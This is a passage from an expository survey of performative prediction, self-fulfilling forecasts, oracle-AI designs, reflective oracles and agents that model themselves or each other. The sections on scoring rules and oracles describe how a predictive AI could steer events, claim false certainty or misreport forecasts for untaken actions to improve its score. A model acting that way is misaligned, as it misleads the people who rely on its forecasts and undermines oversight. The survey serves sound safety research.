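A forecaster who makes many forecasts is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that no Bayesian forecaster is calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. The proof makes the chance of rain depend on the forecast *x* through a function with no fixed point. The chance is *x* + ½ if *x* is at most one half, and 1 − *x* otherwise. It then rains on 80 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, and on 30 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast.

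In the same year, the statistician Philip Dawid gave a simpler example, in which it rains exactly when the forecast probability of rain is below one half. Every deterministic forecasting method fails on the resulting sequence.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who chooses forecasts at random can be calibrated whatever the weather. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, trace this to balancing new errors against old ones. Suppose days with a 50 percent forecast have had three more rainy days than they should have, and days with a 51 percent forecast have had one too few. The forecaster now announces 50 percent with probability ¼ and 51 percent with probability ¾. Rain would make the record worse if the forecast was 50 percent and better if it was 51 percent. Weighted by the probabilities and the existing errors, these effects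 almost cancel, as do the opposite effects of a dry day. The expected record therefore hardly gets worse, and the average error shrinks over time.

Unless some forecast already has a perfect record and can be used again, there is always a suitable pair of neighbouring forecasts, because it can only have rained too often on days with a 0 percent forecast and too rarely on days with a 100 percent forecast.

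Foster and Vohra's guarantee requires that whoever controls the weather doesn't see the random draw. An opponent who sees the announced number can still make it rain whenever that number is below one half. People who react to a published forecast see the number, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

Foster and Hart show that even a deterministic forecaster can meet a weaker standard of calibration when its forecasts are public. This standard pools days with nearly equal forecasts. In Dawid's example, the forecaster could alternate between 49.9 and 50.1 percent. It rains after every forecast of 49.9 and never after 50.1, so it rains on half the days with a forecast of about 50 percent. But anyone who looked at the decimals would know the weather for certain. Foster and Hart say that "backcasting" describes calibration better than "forecasting", because the method corrects for past errors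 without predicting tomorrow's weather.

Perdomo proves that a program can learn randomised forecasts that meet a similar standard, however abruptly people react to the forecast. These forecasts may still be nearly worthless. In Perdomo's example, announcing a forecast *p* makes the chance of the event *p* + 0.01 if *p* is at most one half, and *p* − 0.01 if it is higher. Randomising between one half and a slightly higher number is calibrated in the pooled sense, but the average squared error is about 0.25, no better than for a coin toss. Announcing 1 makes the event 99 percent likely and cuts the error to 0.01. Perdomo regards this as better performance because a good predictor should steer outcomes, but steering is what people worry about in an oracle AI.

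### What a score rewards

In the bank example, announcing 0 saves the bank and announcing 1 ruins it, so either forecast would prove correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to provide. Whether it would use this power for some purpose depends partly on how its developers train it.

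One natural method is to reward the AI with a strictly proper scoring rule. If forecasts can't affect events, such a rule gives an honest forecast a higher expected score than any other. The Brier score, for example, penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

(*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*),

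where (*p* − *r*)² measures the forecast's error and *r*(1 − *r*) measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster with no influence over *r* can reduce only the error. A forecaster with influence can also make the event more predictable.

Suppose announcing a forecast *p* makes the chance of the event *r*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*, and the forecaster is penalized by the squared error. The only correct forecast is 0.6, which has an expected penalty of 0.24. Announcing 1 raises the chance to 0.8 and lowers the expected penalty to 0.20, of which 0.04 comes from the gap between the forecast and the true chance and 0.16 from the remaining uncertainty about the outcome. The forecaster therefore does best by claiming the event is certain, even though its chance is only 0.8.

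*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that proper scores can reward manipulation and proposed a rule that uses audits to discourage it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved that the problem affects all strictly proper rules. For each such rule, people could respond to forecasts in a way that makes exactly one forecast correct but gives an incorrect forecast a better score. If a smooth response is drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never correct, except possibly when it gives some outcome zero probability.

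For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that keep the error below any chosen limit, provided we know how steeply the probability of "yes" can change with the forecast. Under these rules, the reward for accuracy varies exponentially with the forecast. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for an accurate forecast near two thirds but only a few cents for one near one half. Every rule with this guarantee has that drawback, and no rule provides the guarantee for three or more outcomes. When several forecasts would be correct, the forecaster also scores best by giving either the highest or the lowest, so it still has a reason to prefer one future over another.

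These results assume that the forecaster knows how people will respond and uses this to maximise its score. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider training that treats outcomes as if the forecast didn't affect them. Each update moves the forecast towards the outcome that followed the previous forecast, without rewarding the forecaster for having changed that outcome. If this process settles, the final forecast is correct. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 0.4 moves to 0, and one that starts at 0.6 moves to 1. The forecast still determines whether the bank survives under this training.

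### One forecast for each reaction

An oracle can give a separate forecast for each way people might react. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half. Distancing prevents the infections, and without it there are many, so no single forecast is correct. But the forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does.

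A conditional forecast, which predicts infections for each listed reaction, can be correct even if people act on it, as long as it affects infections only through those reactions and nothing else influences both the reactions and the infections. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed exactly when both conditions hold.

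The forecaster may still have a reason to lie, because nobody can check the forecast for an action that nobody took. In an example adapted from earlier work, one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time, and the decision maker takes whichever is forecast as more likely to succeed. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that the better action succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the decision maker takes the worse one, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19 because that action's result is easier to predict.

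Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't solve this in general, and they offer two repairs. If users always take the action that looks best, they can reward the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. But this gives the AI a stake in what happens, which an oracle was supposed to avoid. Users can also estimate how unpredictable the outcome was and subtract that from the penalty, so that only the forecast's error counts. In the example with *r*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*, false certainty then receives a penalty of 0.04 and the correct forecast receives none. The estimate requires at least two observations for each reaction that occurs. This method also gives all correct forecasts the same score, so it doesn't determine which one the AI will choose.

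*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes having two or more predictors compete in a zero-sum game, where one predictor's gain is another's loss. If they are equally well informed, making the outcome easier to predict helps them all equally, so none gains an advantage. The paper proves that zero-sum competition removes the incentive to influence which action people take, and that no other symmetric way of scoring the predictors together does so. Models trained this way in a toy environment did not learn to influence the choice of action. The proof assumes that predictors aim only to maximize their scores, so it doesn't cover a predictor that has acquired some other goal.

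### Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle to remove the AI's incentive to steer events through its answers. A separate system occasionally erases an answer before anyone reads it. Training uses only those occasions, so the AI learns to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the incentive disappears because events after people read an answer don't affect the AI's reward.

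But the published answers can be wrong. In an experiment from the 2017 paper, publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. If a company would have earned 6 without a published prediction, the ideal counterfactual answer is 6, but once people read that answer, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The forecast that stays correct after publication is 10.5.

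Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that an answer that assumes nobody will read it describes the wrong world, because the person who asked will read it. This objection is serious if an investor wants to know the actual profit, but much less so if the oracle's job is to give warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that defeat themselves. An engineer who asks whether a bridge will collapse if nobody hears the forecast can use the answer to prevent the collapse. The 2021 design also avoids real erasures by including them only in the world model the AI uses for planning.

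Hiding one system's answer may not be enough if another AI publishes a similar one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) therefore concludes that the model should predict a world without any powerful AI systems. The model's answers will apply less to the real world as such systems become more common.

### Removing the choice

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI that can forecast the effects of its own answers but has no reason to prefer one effect over another. It learns from a fixed dataset, and the consequences of its answers never influence its training. The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain assumptions hold. The main one is that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce, because causing serious harm would require coordinated errors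 on many questions. This argument doesn't cover harm from a single correct forecast, such as one that ruins a bank. A separate guardrail is meant to withhold answers that the predictor expects to be harmful. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people.

An AI without preferences still has to give some answer when several are correct. Heitzig proposes that it report a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed rule. He calls a set strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that can result when readers act on any part of it. The AI reports the smallest such set, which always exists.

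Suppose an event has a 0.4 chance of happening if the oracle gives no answer. If the oracle answers with a set of probabilities, readers may adopt only part of the set, and the chance becomes 0.3 + 0.5*p*, where *p* is the highest number in the part they adopt. The set must contain 0.4 because readers may ignore the answer. It must also contain 0.5, the chance that results if readers adopt 0.4, and then 0.55, 0.575 and so on, approaching 0.6. Heitzig's simpler version reports the whole interval from 0.4 to 0.6.

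The oracle needs a good estimate of how people would react to every possible set, which is far more than it needs for a single forecast. The smallest set may also leave out some of the correct forecasts. A variant by Heitzig includes them all, but for the bank the set would contain both 0 and 1, which doesn't help a depositor decide whether to withdraw. The rule prevents the AI from choosing among the correct forecasts, but the designers who choose the rule still influence what people do.

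### The verdicts

| Argument | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A contrarian is unpredictable in principle (Scriven) | Goes through only against a universal or exact version | A chooser with enough computing power can escape a given predictor. No chooser has been shown to escape them all. |
| Publishing a forecast makes it wrong (Morgenstern) | Dissolved at a price | A continuous response has a correct forecast, but it may have several, and the choice among them can affect what happens. |
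| A downward jump leaves no correct forecast (Scriven) | Goes through only against a universal or exact version | It can rule out every single-number forecast. A separate forecast for each reaction can still be correct. |
| No deterministic forecaster is always calibrated (Oakes, Dawid) | Dissolved at a price | The forecaster must hide a random draw or pool nearby forecasts, and the results may be of little use. |
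| Scores reward steering (Oesterheld and colleagues) | Not a self-reference argument | The problem is an incentive, and it arises even when there is exactly one correct forecast. |

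## Can an agent reason about a world that contains itself?

Like a forecaster whose answers change events, an agent that plans is part of the world it models. To choose well, it has to predict the results of each action, which may depend on its own later decisions or on machines that reason as it does. The objection is that no agent can model such a world exactly, because the model would have to include the agent's own modelling.

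An agent can store a model of a world that contains itself, since a program can contain its own text, as the first section explained. The difficulty is working out what that text will do. If an agent predicts itself by running a copy, that copy runs another copy, and so on, so none of them finishes. The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Fallenstein and colleagues quote, observed that a machine can't "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action".

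### A world that contradicts its predictor

Dawid's weather from the previous section defeats every deterministic forecaster, and a similar construction defeats any bit-predicting program that always finishes. The world can run the predictor on the bits so far and output whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor never improves, although the world is a short program with no randomness.

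A predictor that learns every computable world can't be computable itself. Solomonoff's ideal predictor is an example. It mixes the forecasts of all programs, halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length, and shifts weight towards the programs that predict well. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, chooses its actions using a mixture of this kind. AIXI is uncomputable and considers only computable worlds, so no world it considers contains AIXI. According to MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, AIXI therefore can't accurately model a game against another AIXI.

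A halting oracle, a device that correctly reports whether any ordinary program stops, doesn't solve the problem, because a world containing the same device can do the opposite of what the improved predictor predicts. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that this happens with every deterministic oracle. A stronger oracle makes the old ideal predictor computable, but it also creates a larger class of worlds, whose ideal predictor isn't computable even with that oracle.

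### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues' reflective oracles answer questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. A query consists of a machine M and a fraction *p*, and it asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than *p*. For machines that always finish and return 0 or 1, the oracle must meet two conditions:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle always answers "yes".
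- If M returns 1 with probability less than *p*, the oracle always answers "no".

If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer "yes" with any probability, with a fresh random draw on each call. Both answers are acceptable because "yes" means "at least *p*" and "no" means "at most *p*".

The contrary machine from the first section queries the oracle about whether its own probability of returning "yes" is above one half, then returns the opposite of the answer. Only an oracle that answers "yes" half the time can be right about this machine.

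Now suppose the threshold is 0.3. If the machine returned 1 with probability above 0.3, the oracle would always answer "yes", and the machine would never return 1. If the probability were below 0.3, the oracle would always answer "no", and the machine would always return 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.3. Since the machine returns 1 exactly when the oracle answers "no", the oracle must answer "yes" with probability 0.7. A fair coin would no longer work, because the machine would return 1 half the time, and the oracle would then have to answer "yes" every time.

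The 0.7 is the value that keeps the machine exactly at the threshold. It doesn't measure how likely "yes" is to be true, since either answer is acceptable here. If the machine instead asks three times and reverses the majority answer, the oracle must answer "yes" with probability about 0.64, which makes "no" the majority answer 30 percent of the time.

### Why a consistent oracle exists

The oracle has to find such values for infinitely many machines at once, and the right value for one can depend on the values for others. To show that this is possible, Fallenstein and colleagues consider long lists of numbers. A list contains the probability of a "yes" for every query, and the probability of eventually returning 1 for every machine at every stage of its computation. Each number has to agree with the rest:

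- A machine that has finished gets the number it returned, 0 or 1.
- A machine about to take an ordinary step gets the number of the stage it moves to.
- A machine about to flip a coin or consult the oracle gets the average of the two possible next stages, weighted by their probabilities.
- A query gets 1 if its machine's number is above *p*, 0 if it is below, and anything from 0 to 1 if it is equal.

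A square graph shows this for the machine with threshold 0.3. The horizontal axis is *x*, the oracle's actual probability of answering "yes", and the vertical axis is the probability that the conditions require. The required value is 1 when *x* is below 0.7 and 0 when it is above. At 0.7 every value is acceptable, so a vertical line joins the two levels. The two probabilities are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, which must cross the vertical line at the consistent answer, 0.7. If the oracle couldn't answer at random, the vertical line would be missing and the diagonal would pass through the gap, leaving no consistent answer.

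An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that there is a list in which every number agrees with the rest. Christiano and colleagues also used the theorem to show that probabilities satisfying their reflection principle exist.

### Choosing an action with one question

An agent can use the oracle to find its best action. Suppose it must choose action 0 or action 1, and a program W computes the outcome of each. W may contain other machines that consult the oracle, including copies of the agent, so if the agent ran W itself, it might start an endless chain of simulations.

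Let *u*₀ and *u*₁ be the utilities of the two outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program E that runs W for both actions and returns 1 with probability

(*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2.

If W involves chance, E's overall probability of returning 1 depends in the same way on the average utilities, so it is above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher average utility. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, then takes action 1 if the answer is "yes" and action 0 if it is "no".

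In Fallenstein and colleagues' example, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. If we give these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0.75, E returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers "no" and the agent takes the $20. The agent never runs E. It calls the oracle once and stops, so other programs can safely include the agent. An agent with more than two actions compares each new one with the best so far.

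Now the world also contains a copy of the agent. Each copy takes one of two roads, and the utility is 1 if they take different roads and 0 if they take the same one. If the other copy takes road 1 with probability *x*, then road 1 is worth 1 − *x* on average and road 0 is worth *x*, so E returns 1 with probability 1 − *x*. This is again the contrary machine with threshold one half. Each copy therefore takes each road half the time, and neither could do better by changing its choice.

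### Programs that never finish

An agent with broad hypotheses about the world has to consider programs that might run forever. Suppose a machine returns 1 with probability 0.2, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never finishes. Under the extended definition of a reflective oracle, each machine has a cut-off, and the oracle answers "yes" for thresholds below it and "no" for thresholds above it. For this machine, the cut-off can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5.

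If the cut-off is 0.4, the oracle treats the machine as if it returned 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. This divides the missing 0.3 between the two results, which Kusum calls completion. Another machine can find the cut-off to any precision by querying the oracle at 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.375 and so on. But the cut-off doesn't show whether the first machine finishes, because a machine that always finishes and returns 1 with probability 0.4 has the same cut-off.

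Completion gives every program a definite probability for the next bit, even if the program would never produce one. That makes an ideal predictor possible within the class of worlds it predicts. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, construct a mixture of this kind for agents' strategies, and Kusum uses their method for sequences of bits. Let ξ(σ) be the probability that the predictor gives to a sequence σ. For every hypothesis ν in the class,

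ξ(σ) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(σ),

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest description of ν. A hypothesis with a 100-bit description can therefore never give the observed sequence more than 2¹⁰⁰ times the probability that the predictor gives it, however long the sequence gets.

Suppose the contrary world now asks the oracle whether the predictor's probability for a 1 is above one half, and outputs the opposite of the answer. This world is now one of the predictor's hypotheses, so the predictor's forecasts must approach the true probabilities. Whenever the oracle's answer is certain, the forecast is wrong by at least one half, so with probability 1 the oracle gives only finitely many certain answers. After the last one, the forecast is always exactly one half and the next bit depends on a random answer from the oracle, so the predictor has nothing more to learn even though the world still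 contradicts every answer.

Kusum shows that a predictor inside its own class can also learn things that Solomonoff's original predictor may miss. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn this pattern. For the predictor inside its own class, Kusum constructs a hypothesis that is certain of the repetition at even positions and copies that predictor's forecasts at odd ones. The two do equally well on the odd bits, so the limit on the hypothesis's total advantage over the predictor applies to the even bits alone. If that limit is 100 bits, the predictor can give the repeated bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times.

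### Approximating the oracle

The original existence proof gives no way to compute a reflective oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs one that is limit-computable. At stage *k*, the algorithm proposes answers to the first *k* queries, with probabilities in steps of 1/2^*k*. It runs each machine in those queries for at most *k* steps and rejects the proposal if the results already violate the conditions. Otherwise it tries to extend the proposal to the next stage, and backtracks if no extension works.

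The proposals converge to a reflective oracle, but no program can calculate such an oracle to whatever precision we choose. If a program could, a machine could use it to calculate the probability that the oracle answers "yes" to a question about that machine, and then do the opposite. Because the machine would use no random numbers, the oracle would have to answer with certainty, and the machine would contradict that answer.

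A machine that merely asks the oracle can't do this, because it sees a random answer and not the probability behind it.

### Where random answers stop helping

Random answers didn't help the coin-flipping gate in an earlier section because every update either is an improvement or isn't, so only one answer is ever acceptable. For the oracle, both answers are acceptable whenever a machine's probability equals the threshold.

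Panigrahy and Sharan's calibrated predictor didn't work with random answers either, because a program could sample it many times and do the opposite of whichever answer seemed more common. We can write a similar machine for a reflective oracle. It repeatedly queries the oracle about its own output at the threshold one half until it has strong evidence that one answer is more common, then returns the opposite.

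If the oracle answers "yes" exactly half the time, the machine rarely finds such evidence and almost always runs forever. The oracle can assign the missing probability arbitrarily, so answering at random is consistent. A halting predictor can't do this, because it must detect whether a program runs forever. If it answers "halts" half the time about a program that almost never halts, it isn't calibrated.

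Leike and colleagues prove that reflective oracles can't serve as halting oracles in general. Suppose a machine with access to any reflective oracle answered "stops" with probability above one half for programs that stop and below one half for all others. This probability would never be exactly one half, so the oracle's answers about whether it exceeds one half would be certain, and we could use them to solve the halting problem. We could then calculate the limit-computable oracle to any precision by asking whether its successive approximations will ever move far again. This would let us build a machine that calculates the oracle's probability and does the opposite, which is a contradiction.

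The words "whichever reflective oracle" matter because some reflective oracles give the answers to the halting problem for ordinary programs. If a machine runs forever on every input, an oracle can complete its output in any way, so some oracle sets the cut-off for that machine on input *n* to 1 if program *n* stops and to 0 if it doesn't. Wyeth and colleagues prove more generally that every probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. But an oracle that contains the answers to the halting problem isn't limit-computable, so it is even further from anything we could build.

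### Everyone must consult the same oracle

A machine can query a reflective oracle about whether the machine itself returns 1 with probability greater than one half, then return 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The oracle can consistently always answer "yes", always answer "no", or choose between them at random with equal probability. Different reflective oracles can therefore give different answers, so an agent that uses one oracle to predict a machine that uses another can be certain of a wrong prediction.

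Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a common oracle critical but hard to justify for independent players. They find it more reasonable for a single agent that uses one oracle for beliefs about both itself and its surroundings. More speculatively, they suggest that it might also suit members of a common culture or parts of one mind. The agent's predictions can converge even if its surroundings don't consult the oracle, as long as those surroundings belong to the class the agent considers.

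### An agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI plans by comparing all the ways it could act in the future, and their number grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed a variant called Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions instead. It estimates how much reward would follow each possible action if it then acted as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

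The agent plans only one step ahead, but it also learns from its own choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why this might make up for the short planning horizon. Once the agent has learned to predict that it will plan one step ahead, planning one step on top of that prediction amounts to planning two steps ahead. If this keeps repeating, the agent may eventually choose as well as a full planner.

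Catt and colleagues' argument for this assumed that the agent's actual policy (its rule for choosing actions) is among the policies in its model of itself. They didn't give a class of policies for which this is true. The class of computable policies has the same problem that excludes AIXI from its own hypotheses, since an ideal mixture of computable policies isn't itself computable.

Wyeth and colleagues close this gap with a reflective oracle. The policies computable with this oracle include a mixture that covers the whole class and a Self-AIXI agent that uses the mixture to predict itself. The agent also needs the oracle to make its final choice of action. A machine can estimate the values of two actions ever more precisely without finding out whether they are exactly equal, but a single oracle query always returns an action at least as good as the other.

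This proves that the agent's beliefs about itself can be consistent, but not that it will learn to act well. For that, Catt and colleagues also needed a condition that, roughly, the agent's expected later behaviour must not fall much further short of the best possible after an unusual action than after a normal one. Wyeth and colleagues left this condition open and called it slightly unnatural.

Meulemans and colleagues then showed that this condition can fail. They constructed a computable environment and a prior favouring simple programs for which Self-AIXI never learns to choose as well as a full planner with the same beliefs, even though the agent's hypotheses include the world it is in. The example builds on earlier work about dogmatic priors, which can make an agent so sure that departing from its habits would be disastrous that it never does so. Planning any fixed number of steps ahead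 doesn't prevent this in general. An agent that plans further ahead over time doesn't need the condition, but it loses much of the reduction in computation that made self-prediction attractive.

### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues also propose an alternative to reflective oracles. They describe the agent and its surroundings as one program, a universe, which outputs the agent's actions and observations in turn. The agent predicts both using a reflective universal inductor, which is a mixture over all universes of a certain kind. These universes can query an oracle about the inductor's own predictions. They prove that a consistent inductor exists for every suitable prior, but don't know whether each prior has only one.

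| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Does machine M return 1 with probability greater than *p*? | Does the inductor give the next bit a probability greater than *p*? |
| Programs that never finish | The oracle fills in the missing probability. | The mixture leaves the missing probability out. |
| Initial beliefs | Agents may have different priors. | All agents have the same prior. |
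| Calls to the oracle | A machine may make any number. | A machine must set a limit for each bit before its first call. |
| Planning | Agents can plan over an infinite horizon. | Agents plan approximately, over a finite horizon that may grow. |

The inductor's main advantage is how it handles programs that never finish. A reflective oracle may complete them with arbitrary numbers unrelated to simplicity, which then affect the predictor's forecasts. The inductor avoids this, so it stays closer to Solomonoff's original idea. Meulemans and colleagues concede that the difference matters little if we care only about worlds that keep producing output, because predictors with reflective oracles learn those too.

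The main drawback is the limit on calls. It prevents a machine from sampling the oracle so many times that a tiny change in the oracle's probabilities makes the machine's output jump. The machine that waited for strong evidence about its own oracle could do that, and the reflective oracle handled that machine by filling in the missing probability. The inductor leaves that probability out, so it can't use the same solution.

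In any universe that satisfies these limits, the inductor's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. This includes universes with several agents that all use the inductor, provided they plan approximately. Such agents can therefore learn to predict themselves and one another without an endless chain of simulations.

### From the ideal agent to a real one

None of these constructions gives engineers a usable program. Leike and colleagues' algorithm can run on an ordinary computer, but nobody can say how long it must run before its answers about a particular machine are good enough to act on. Kusum's inequality limits the predictor's total disadvantage, but if the shortest description of the agent's surroundings takes a billion bits, the limit is also a billion bits, and an agent could make a fatal mistake long before reaching it.

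Meulemans and colleagues see their agents as a theoretical model for AI agents built on large pretrained networks, which also predict both observations and actions. The comparison may suggest useful experiments, but the guarantees don't carry over, because a language model's predictions about itself come from its training, and nothing in that training ensures they are consistent with what it then does.

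Consistent self-prediction doesn't make an agent safe. An agent with a reflective oracle can query it to find the best action under any utility function, including one that rewards opening a dam's floodgates. Such an agent could correctly predict that it will open the floodgates, and then open them.

Most real agents don't need an exact model of themselves. A delivery robot can plan its route by representing itself as a point that moves at one metre per second and needs charging every four hours. This model leaves out the planning software, and the robot can correct small errors on the way. A rough model isn't enough when the outcome depends on details of the agent's own reasoning, for example when another machine tries to predict the agent and do the opposite.

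### The verdicts

| Argument | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No computable predictor learns every computable world | Goes through only against a universal or exact version | Each predictor has a world that contradicts it. A predictor for a narrower range of worlds can succeed. |
| An agent can't model a world that contains its equal | Dissolved at a price | A reflective oracle gives consistent predictions, but no program can calculate one to a chosen precision, and all the machines involved must consult the same one. |
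| Self-AIXI lies outside its own hypotheses | Dissolved at a price | With a reflective oracle, the agent belongs to the class of policies it considers. |
| Self-AIXI may never learn to plan well (Meulemans and colleagues) | Not a self-reference argument | The agent's initial beliefs can keep it from trying better actions, even when its hypotheses include the true world. |

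## Do agents that model each other fall into an endless regress?

Some alignment proposals rely on several AIs that understand, check or make commitments to one another. To predict agent B, agent A may have to predict what B expects A to do, which depends on what B thinks A expects B to do, and so on. The objection is that this reasoning never ends, so the agents can't form accurate beliefs about each other or rely on each other's commitments. The previous section showed that copies of an agent can predict each other if they share a reflective oracle, a device that may answer at random when a probability equals the threshold it is asked about. The problem is harder for agents that don't know each other's strategies at first and have to learn them.

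### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin. Ann wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ. Either player could always win by predicting the other's choice with certainty. They can't both win, so they can't both predict each other with certainty. Binmore similarly remarked that a machine can't predict its opponents perfectly and also take part in the game.

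This contradiction rules out only mutual certainty. The regress arises if Ann and Bob predict each other by simulation, because Ann's simulation of Bob then has to include Bob's simulation of Ann, and neither finishes. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by reasoning about what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks.

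Game theorists usually avoid the regress by assuming players choose a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time. Each can then know the other's strategy exactly without being able to exploit it. But the assumption doesn't explain how the players come to expect these strategies. If your opponent in rock, paper, scissors has mostly chosen rock, you have a good reason to choose paper and no obvious reason to randomise.

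### The grain of truth problem

Suppose Ann and Bob play the same game repeatedly. Each starts with probabilities for the other's possible strategies, updates them after every round, and plays whatever has the highest expected payoff. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players learn to predict each other and eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, provided that each initially gives positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses. This is known as the "grain of truth" condition.

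That condition is hard to meet. Bob's strategy is a best reply to his own beliefs, so the strategies Ann considers must include best replies to beliefs about those same strategies. If both consider only computable strategies, Bob's best reply may be uncomputable, so Ann would not consider it, just as AIXI's hypotheses did not include AIXI itself.

A short list can work, as Kalai and Lehrer showed with the prisoner's dilemma. In one version of this game, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect.

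Every strategy on Kalai and Lehrer's list cooperates until a certain round and then defects forever, but starts defecting early if the other player defects first. If Ann is sure that Bob will first defect in round 10, her best reply is to defect from round 9, and that strategy is also on the list. But no strategy on the list forgives even one defection. Listing all possible strategies doesn't work either, because there are too many to give each one a positive probability.

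### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar proved in papers from 1997 and 2005 that in games like matching pennies, no class of strategies meets all of these conditions:

- *Learnability.* Each player learns to predict the other.
- *Caution and symmetry.* The class includes simple variations of its strategies, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- *Purity.* For every strategy that randomises, the class includes a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability ε.
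- *Consistency.* Each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

The conflict arises roughly as follows. Suppose Bob uses a nearly best reply from the class. By purity, some deterministic strategy always shows a side that Bob shows with probability greater than ε. By symmetry, Ann could use that strategy. Bob would then learn to predict her coin and should always show the other side. But he matches her coin with probability greater than ε, so he isn't responding optimally to what he has learned.

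Wyeth and colleagues' class lacks purity. It contains every strategy that a machine can compute with one particular reflective oracle. Suppose the machines are numbered, and consider a strategy that in round *t* queries the oracle about which side machine *t* would show, then shows the other. If machine 40 computes a deterministic strategy, the new strategy always shows the opposite side in round 40 when faced with the same situation. So no deterministic strategy in the class can imitate the new one in every round.

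Here, this diagonal argument resolves the problem. The machine that computes the new strategy also has a number, and in the round with that number the oracle answers at random, which avoids a contradiction. Ordinary computable strategies satisfy purity because a program can estimate a strategy's probabilities and choose a side whose probability clearly exceeds ε. With the oracle, however, the estimate may depend on random answers.

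Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if each payoff in matching pennies is changed by a small random amount drawn from a continuous range, at least one player never learns to predict the other. Players who maximise their expected payoff randomise only if both sides of the coin are worth exactly the same to them, which now has probability zero. Their choices are therefore deterministic, and a player who learned to predict the other would win every time. The loser could not also have learned to predict the winner, or he would have chosen the other side.

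Wyeth and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't apply to their class. There are only countably many machines, so the class can't cover every real number that might be added to a payoff. The oracle also fills in the missing probabilities of machines that may never finish, which changes the players' expectations enough to make heads and tails worth exactly the same. The first reason seems fair, since computers store payoffs with finite precision. The second is more troubling for building such players, because a player with only an approximate oracle might see a tiny advantage in heads and show heads every time.

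### What the players learn

Leike and colleagues published a solution to the grain of truth problem in 2016. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, say it did not state or prove Kalai and Lehrer's version quite correctly. Their newer proof uses a mixture ζ like the one described in the previous section. ζ covers every strategy in the class and is itself in the class. If Ann uses ζ as her belief about Bob, her predictions can't stay bad forever.

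If Bob also uses ζ as his belief about Ann, he can use the oracle to find a best reply, so that reply belongs to the class too. Ann's belief ζ therefore gives that reply some weight. Bob's belief likewise gives some weight to Ann's best reply, so both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth.

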